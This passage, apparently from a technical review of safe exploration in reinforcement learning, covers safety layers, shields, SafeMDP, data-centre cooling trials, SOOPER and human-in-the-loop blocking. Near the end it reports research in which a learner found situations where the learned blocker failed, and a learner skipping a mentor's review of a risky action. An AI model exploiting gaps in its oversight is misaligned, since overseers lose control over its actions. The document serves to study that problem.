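Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs can achieve the same best result. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the corrector was part of the policy. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 1.44 for (2, 1) and 4 for (2.64, 1.48), which again pushes the learner towards the safe range. For correctors inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues trained a second critic to predict future penalties. With suitable remedies, putting the corrector inside the policy matched or beat the other design on a range of tasks.

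Evidence on penalising learners for corrected actions is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues found that the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. Their drone had to hover in a safe position, so avoiding corrections also helped with the task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, penalised learners settled on a longer route than the best one. The penalty may have kept them away from a good route that ran close to danger.

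Alshiekh and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the learner never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Even with a penalty, the final policy isn't guaranteed to be safe on its own. Videos from the safety layer's spaceship tests show corrections becoming less frequent during training, but operators would still need to keep the layer running.

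A learner's dependence on the corrector matters when a sensor fails or someone switches the corrector off for maintenance. Operators can measure this dependence by logging both the proposed and the executed action and counting how often they differ. If they log only executed actions, the next learner's data will contain almost no unsafe ones, as happens in a plant with a fallback controller.

### When no safe action is left

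The correction formula always gives an answer, but the machine may be unable to carry it out. Suppose the hall has already reached 28°C and the policy proposes no change. The layer computes a multiplier of 1 and a correction of (−0.8, −0.6), which means 8 points more fan speed and 6 points more valve opening. If the fans are already at 95 per cent, they can add only 5 of those 8 points.

According to Krasowski and colleagues, the system will always have a permitted action if it starts in a verified state and every state that a permitted action can lead to also offers at least one. Shields and predictive filters meet this condition by planning ahead, but a one-step safety layer does not check it. Even where a safe action exists, the program may fail to find it. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, small rounding errors sometimes left the search for the closest safe action without a solution,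 so they recommend keeping an earlier plan or a fallback controller ready.

Outside events can also leave no safe action, as when another driver swerves. Designers often weaken the safety requirement to exclude unavoidable violations caused by someone else. This makes it possible to prove that the car meets the requirement, but it doesn't prevent the collision. The check also relies on measurements, so even a perfect filter can let the hall overheat if a temperature sensor reads too low.

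## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

Every corrector needs some knowledge of danger before it starts. A short argument shows that even a very careful learner can't build up that knowledge from harmless trials alone.

### Why a learner has to know something first

Suppose two server halls have only ever run their fans between 80 and 100 per cent of full speed, with identical readings. Running the fans at 60 per cent would cool the servers well enough and cut the electricity bill in the tolerant hall, but would destroy the servers in the fragile hall. A learner gets the same readings from both halls until it tries 60 per cent, so its chance $q$ of ever trying it is the same in both. The chance of finding the saving in the tolerant hall therefore equals the chance of destroying the servers in the fragile one. A learner that never tries 60 per cent keeps the fragile hall safe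 but keeps overpaying for electricity in the tolerant one.

Neither a better algorithm nor more years of logs at the old settings can separate these two chances. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls safe exploration without prior knowledge an impossible task, giving the example of a safety measure that can change abruptly between neighbouring situations. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) similarly argues that a learner with no model of its surroundings can discover dangerous events only by causing them.

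Every guarantee of safe exploration therefore rests on something that rules out the fragile hall, or at least gives warning of it. The usual sources are:

- a safe seed, such as the fan speeds from 90 to 100 per cent;
- smoothness, meaning a bound on how much a safety reading can change between similar settings;
- a model of the system whose largest possible error is known;
- an adviser who can recognise danger before the learner meets it.

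Most methods combine several of these, because the learner needs a safe seed to start from and smoothness to move beyond it. Yang and colleagues prove that some form of continuity is necessary. Without it, measurements inside the set of actions certified as safe do not change the learner's predictions outside the set, so the set cannot grow.

### The expansion loop

Turchetta and colleagues describe a procedure, SafeMDP, that starts from a seed and works outward.

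1. Take the seed as the first certified set.
2. For each certified state $s'$, calculate $l(s')$, the lowest value of the safety measure that fits the readings so far. Certify another state $s$ if

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

   where $d$ is the distance between the two states, $L$ is the most the measure can change per unit of distance, and $h$ is the lowest safe value.
3. Admit a newly certified state only if the learner can reach it from the present set and return through certified states.
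4. Among the admitted states, find those where a favourable reading would certify something new. Go to the most uncertain one by a safe path and measure there.
5. Update the bounds and repeat until the remaining uncertainty at these states is below a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the hall's limit is 27°C and the seed is 90 to 100 per cent fan speed. The engineers are sure that the temperature rises by at most 0.2°C for each point of fan speed removed, and that readings are wrong by at most 0.2°C. Unknown to the learner, the hall is at 25°C at 90 per cent and warms by only 0.08°C per point. If the learner reads 25°C at 90 per cent, the true temperature could be as high as 25.2°C. That is 1.8°C below the limit, so the learner can safely cut fan speed by up to nine points.

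| Fan speed tried | Reading | Worst case | Lowest speed now certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25.00°C | 25.20°C | 81.0% |
| 81% | 25.72°C | 25.92°C | 75.6% |
| 75.6% | 26.15°C | 26.35°C | 72.4% |
| 72.4% | 26.41°C | 26.61°C | 70.4% |

Each step covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 67.5 per cent, so the learner never goes below that speed. The hall would stay within its limit down to 65 per cent, but at 67.5 per cent the reading is 26.8°C, and the possible measurement error is as large as the remaining margin.

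### Being able to come back

Step 3 builds on an idea from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Most exploration algorithms assume that a learner can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. Physical systems seldom have this property. The paper's examples are a model helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash, and a skier, who should not enter a valley that has no lift. BCOOLER's chillers are a milder case. A chiller that had just stopped had to stay off for up to two hours, so a hall that was cool when the chiller stopped could be short of cooling an hour later.

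They define safety by asking what would happen if someone called off the exploration at a random time $T$. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

where $S_T$ is the state at that time. The same return policy has to serve for every version of the world that the learner considers possible. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the only way back from a certain room is through the upper door on one map and the lower door on the other. A way back certainly exists, but a learner that cannot tell the maps apart has an even chance of choosing the wrong door.

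Deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition penalizes every move with an uncertain outcome. For a move that succeeds with probability $p$, the penalty in their tests is $2p(1-p)$, about twice the amount needed. Their method first finds the best policy for returning under these penalties, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the chance of returning above $\delta$.

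They tested this on height data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no return requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious setting in the table led to more learning. The rover learned most when it was allowed up to a 30 per cent chance of being stranded, a risk few missions would accept. When the required chance of being able to return was 100 per cent, the rover could not explore at all. Checking the return route only against the average of the possible maps did as badly as having no requirement, even with the required chance set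 to 98 per cent.

### Gaussian processes

A fixed bound such as 0.2°C per point is crude because it applies equally everywhere. SafeMDP therefore also uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After each reading, the process gives every unmeasured state a mean and a standard deviation, which is small for states that resemble the measured ones.

With one exact reading $y$, a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation $s$, the prediction at distance $d$ is

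$$\text{mean} = \rho\,y, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ is the distance over which the function typically changes. The learner certifies a state if the mean minus $\sqrt\beta$ standard deviations is still safe. Suppose the hall is 2°C below its limit at 90 per cent fan speed, $s$ is 2°C and $\ell$ is 20 points. The table shows the predicted margin below the limit at three untried speeds.

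| Fan speed | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Worst case, $\sqrt\beta = 1.41$ | Worst case, $\sqrt\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.94°C | 0.49°C | 1.24°C | 0.46°C |
| 80% | 1.77°C | 0.94°C | 0.43°C | −1.06°C |
| 75% | 1.51°C | 1.31°C | −0.35°C | −2.43°C |

With the smaller $\beta$, the learner may go to 80 per cent next, whereas with the larger one it has to stop at 85 and measure there.

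Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole region that it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, with a finite number of measurements. The proof requires

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be and $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements could reveal about it. If $B$ and $\gamma_t$ are both 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, then $\sqrt\beta$ is about 90 at the very first measurement. In the example above, a learner that subtracted 90 standard deviations would hardly leave its seed.

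The SafeMDP experiment used $\beta = 2$, which gives the width of 1.41 in the table, and aimed for safety at each step instead of over the whole run. At that width, a state that only just qualifies as safe has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is correct. The simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater in one corner and a steep hill in another. It could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety limit at 25. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move.

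Each part of the loop mattered. Without the return requirement, the rover reached a place it could not safely leave. With the return requirement but no slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge. When it measured the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could extend the safe region, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of steps. Turchetta and colleagues say that the coarse one-metre grid forced them to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. Nobody could do that tuning by trial and error on a real rover, so the clean run is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests.

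### Random variation around a safe setting

In a cooling plant, an obvious safe starting point is to run the fans and the cold water high. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) studied how far a learner can stray from such a setting, with Google's data centres in mind. This setting, which they call the nominal safe action, is expensive, but if held for long enough it brings the air temperature back below the limit after any routine disturbance.

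Their model predicts the next readings $x_{t+1}$ from the present readings $x_t$ and the settings $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}$$

The learner estimates the matrices $A$ and $B$ from data, along with a bound $\varepsilon$ on the estimation error. It then looks for the largest $\delta$ such that any sequence of settings within distance $\delta$ of the nominal action keeps every reading within its limit, for every model within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. The learner can explore freely within that distance.

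The check covers 20 steps ahead because, as with the safety layer, an action can look safe at the next reading and still make a later violation unavoidable.

The program tests a ball by varying the model and the settings in turn, searching for a combination that breaks a limit. If it finds one, the ball is too big. Otherwise the ball is probably safe, though the search can miss the worst combination. The experiments also checked only whether the average reading stayed within the limit, ignoring the noise.

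In a simplified simulation of one cooling unit, with a step every 30 seconds, the size of the ball depended heavily on the model's accuracy. Once the error exceeded about 2 per cent of the overall size of the model's parameters, the ball shrank to the nominal action alone. A plant that never departs from its nominal action learns little about other settings, so someone has to vouch at the start that a small region around that action is safe. The ball then grows as data accumulate. Exploring in up to 14 overlapping balls, each around a setting already certified, worked better than exploring in one, with an error bound after 20,000 steps of 0.022 rather than 0.031. The actual error with many balls was about a fifth of its bound, so the learner was more cautious than it needed to be.

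Those 20,000 steps amount to nearly a week on a single unit. The trial that Lazic and colleagues ran in a large data centre needed three hours. They did not calculate a safe ball. Each fan speed and valve opening took a random walk within a range that past operation had shown to be safe:

$$u_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(u_t + v\big), \qquad v \text{ uniform between } -\Delta \text{ and } \Delta$$

The clip keeps the setting within its range, and $\Delta$ limits each change because large jumps can wear out the equipment. When there is no history, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

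Three hours was enough partly because the hall has dozens of cooling units in a regular layout. The model assumes that each sensor responds only to the nearest units, and that units in the same position relative to their sensors behave alike, so every unit's random walk helped estimate the same parameters.

Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three datasets to measure the benefit of the exploration, and let each model control the hall for about a day. They compared the cost of fan power and water at times when conditions were on target.

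| Training data | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| A week of the old controllers' logs | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of always taking the best-looking action | 140.4 |

The week of logs held 56 times as much data. But the old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed distance above the water temperature, so a model trained on them could learn that relation and ignore the settings. Server load and water temperature differed between the days, but the exploring model was cheapest in all four combinations of the two. In a separate comparison, it was cheaper overall than the old controllers, though not when the water was cold and the load light. Lazic and colleagues estimated that it could save about 9 per cent of the server floor's cooling costs.

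A separate range for each setting gives weaker protection than a certified ball. If the logs show each fan at 50 per cent at some time, but never more than two at once, then running all the fans at 50 per cent would be within range but untried. The simple rule was good enough here, probably because independent random walks seldom bring dozens of units to their minimum together, and the hall warms slowly enough for somebody to intervene.

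### Starting from a cautious policy

A seed can also be a whole policy. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, called SOOPER, lets a new policy run the system and keeps a cautious one in reserve. At each step it adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and lets the new policy act only if the total is below the cost limit $d$:

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

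$Q$ estimates the cost of taking the new policy's proposed action and following the cautious policy from then on. The method adds a penalty to this estimate wherever the learned model of the system is uncertain. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the run has accumulated a cost of 4, and the estimate is 3 plus a penalty of 2. The total is 9, so the new policy may act. With a penalty of 4, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. As more data are collected, the penalty shrinks and the new policy can act for longer.

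SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the rule would hand control to the cautious policy, and the new policy then receives the reward that the cautious policy is guaranteed to earn from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better without them. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

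SOOPER's safety guarantee applies to the expected cost of each run. Its proof also shows that the total reward lost over $N$ runs, compared with the best permitted policy, grows roughly with $\sqrt N$ when the system is regular enough, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. Earlier guarantees often covered only the final policy's reward and allowed a learner to perform arbitrarily badly during training.

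In five simulated tasks, the researchers prepared the cautious policy on a deliberately inaccurate version of the system. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five and matched or beat the rival methods that also did so. The researchers then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

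Vignola and colleagues replace the surcharge with a set of sampled models. Each is a complete guess about how the system works, consistent with the data so far, and a policy may run only if it meets a slightly tightened cost limit on all of them. For the guarantee, at least one sample has to be close to the truth. The number of samples that ensures this with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

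where $n$ is the number of readings in the state, $B$ bounds the error of the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With $B = 1$, $\phi = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one reading takes 35 samples and five readings take about 800,000. Vignola and colleagues found far fewer sufficient in practice.

Their method also explores differently. It requires each run to gather a minimum amount of information and otherwise pursues reward. Learning stops when no safe policy can gather that much.

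In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, their method kept within the limit at every stage, while a version that checked only the average model violated it in both. On a race car like SOOPER's, the version that relied on the average model again incurred higher costs during training. The car experiment used a small ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian processes in the proof. SOOPER's main experiments made the same substitution, so both guarantees cover idealised versions of the programs that ran.

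### How far the safe region can grow

A learner can finish exploring and still miss the best policy. Vignola and colleagues prove that the final policy is nearly as good as any the learner could reach gradually while staying within a slightly stricter limit. A hall might run well with fast fans and nearly closed valves, and even better with slow fans and open valves, but overheat at every setting in between. A learner that starts with fast fans would never reach the better settings.

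Yang and colleagues treat the end of exploration as an equilibrium. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each action, and a feasible zone is a set of states and actions from which every possible next state is also in the zone. More data make the model less uncertain, which enlarges the zone and allows data to be collected further out. Their method alternates between refining the model and enlarging the zone until neither can improve. In the fan example, 67.5 per cent is an equilibrium, because a reading there does not establish that any setting beyond it is safe. Finding the least uncertain model is equivalent to an NP-hard problem, so their program approximates it. On standard simulated control tasks, the method reached equilibrium within a few rounds without violating a constraint.

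Computing time is another limit, because the time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times the data takes about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed radius $\lambda$. The program stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby states, so an update takes the same time however much data there is. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, this method found nearly three times as many safe states as the Gaussian-process method, much faster and with no safety violations.

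The average has a drawback of its own. Its error bound is

$$L\lambda + \text{a noise term that shrinks with more readings}$$

and the first part never shrinks. With $L$ at 0.2°C per point of fan speed and a radius of two points, the learner has to allow 0.4°C for ever, which in the fan example would stop it at 70 per cent instead of 67.5. A smaller radius reduces this allowance but leaves fewer readings to average. The method also needs to know exactly where each action leads, as SafeMDP does. That is reasonable for a rover on a map, but not for a cooling plant.

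### What it costs never to break the limit

The slack, which is the gap between the safest policy's cost and the limit, largely determines how much data a cautious learner needs. Suppose the machine with a fast and a slow action has a limit of 1 on average cost. If the slow action has zero cost, the slack is 1. A learner whose cost estimates can be wrong by 0.1 has to aim for 0.9, which lowers its reward from 7 to 6.7. If the slow action instead has a cost of 0.9, the slack is 0.1, and the same learner must always choose the slow action. With any less accurate estimates, it could not certify any policy as safe. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so with a tenth of the slack, the learner needs about 100 times as much data before it can certify any policy.

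Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) made this precise in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They compared a learner whose final policy may exceed the limit slightly with one whose final policy may not exceed it. Small violations make the problem as easy as ordinary reinforcement learning. Strict compliance multiplies the data required by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\zeta^2}$$

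where $\zeta$ is the slack in discounted total cost. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total can reach 100. A slack of 50 then multiplies the data by 4, a slack of 5 by 400, and a slack of 1 by 10,000.

Their learner can query a simulator about any state and action, and its violations there do no harm. Vignola and colleagues therefore list the result among those that ensure safety only at the end of learning. A learner on a real plant must also stay safe while it learns, and it can gather data only on the states and actions its policies reach. It presumably needs at least as much data as the simulator learner, although knowing a safe policy from the start helps somewhat.

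Slack matters during learning too. Vignola and colleagues require a starting policy that stays at least $\Delta$ below the limit on every model considered possible at the outset. The closest sampled model then has to match the real system to within

$$\frac{\sigma\,\Delta}{\sqrt{n}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the system's random noise, $T$ the length of a run and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step. With a noise of 0.1, four readings, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and a slack of 10, that is 0.00005. Half the slack halves this tolerance, and a run twice as long cuts it to a quarter. Training with a logarithmic barrier has a similar difficulty, since the learner slows down as it gets close to the limit.

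A plant operator can therefore speed up learning by starting from a more conservative policy, though the plant will use more energy for a while. An old controller that already runs close to its limit is a poor starting point, even if its record is good.

### When the starting knowledge is wrong

A smoothness bound that is too low can let the learner take an unsafe action, but raising the bound for safety slows learning. If the engineers in the fan example had set it at 0.05°C per point, below the true 0.08, the learner would have certified a cut of 36 points from 90 per cent, and the hall would have reached 27.9°C at 54 per cent. If they had doubled their original bound to 0.4, the learner would have needed 14 steps rather than 7 to get within a point of its stopping place.

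Measurements can show that a bound is too low, if two of them differ by more than it allows, but not that it is high enough for untried settings. Suppose fans running below 74 per cent let hot air spill over the racks, suddenly warming the hall by 2°C. Every reading down to 75.6 per cent would look as smooth as before, but the next step, to 72.4 per cent, would take the hall to 28.4°C. The engineers would have mistakenly excluded this fragile hall.

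Methods that rely on models can also fail when their assumptions are wrong. Lu and colleagues' error bound assumes that the readings respond linearly to the settings. SOOPER assumes that the true system is among those its initial model allows. Neural networks in an ensemble, such as BCOOLER's, don't disagree when they share a mistake, so the ensemble gives no warning of it. Lazic and colleagues say that a controller in long-term use may have to explore again to keep up with drift and rare conditions.

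Drift is a problem for the expansion loop. In both SafeMDP and Murali and colleagues' method, each new confidence interval can only narrow the previous one, so the certified set never shrinks. This is sound if the system never changes. In an ageing plant, though, a fan speed that the learner certified in its first year would stay certified after the pipes had clogged. If a new interval doesn't overlap the old one, at least one assumption has failed, and an operator could use this as an alarm.

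The seed itself usually rests on past operation. A year of logs with no violations is consistent with a true rate of about three violations a year. A range that was safe in January may also not be safe in July. The loop certifies only what the sensors measure, so it could approve switching off the cooling unit beside the unmonitored batteries.

### Asking people

An engineer may know about the batteries. People can tell apart halls that look identical to the learner because they have seen other halls or the building's drawings.

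Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this by having a person watch a program learn to play Atari games. The person could replace an unsafe action with a safe one before it took effect, and the program received a penalty for each action blocked. In Space Invaders, for example, the person blocked shots at the player's own shields. After about four hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. Where catastrophes were simple to recognise, the scheme prevented all of them without slowing learning, whereas a learner trained with penalties alone forgot what it had learned about avoiding them and began causing them again. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were harder to recognise, the scheme only reduced them, because the learner found situations in which the network failed to block.

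Saunders and colleagues concluded that the labour would be unmanageable in harder settings. So much labour is needed because dangerous actions are rare. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, a person has to watch about a million to collect 100 dangerous examples for the network, which takes about 280 hours at one second each. A cooling plant makes only 288 decisions a day, so an engineer who spent ten seconds on each would need 48 minutes a day and more than nine years to see a million.

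In later theoretical work, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely a learner can consult a mentor. The learner is scored on its chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe. The chances for individual decisions multiply, so small risks add up. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn and an answer about one situation carries over to similar ones, the learner can ask only about unfamiliar situations. Both the share of decisions that need help and the extra risk relative to the mentor then fall towards zero over time. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to sequences of decisions in which an action can have irreversible effects.

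The result depends on what counts as similar. In the server hall, switching off the corner unit looks much like switching off any other. If an engineer has already approved the learner's request to switch off a unit at the far end, the learner may treat the corner unit as a familiar case and not ask.
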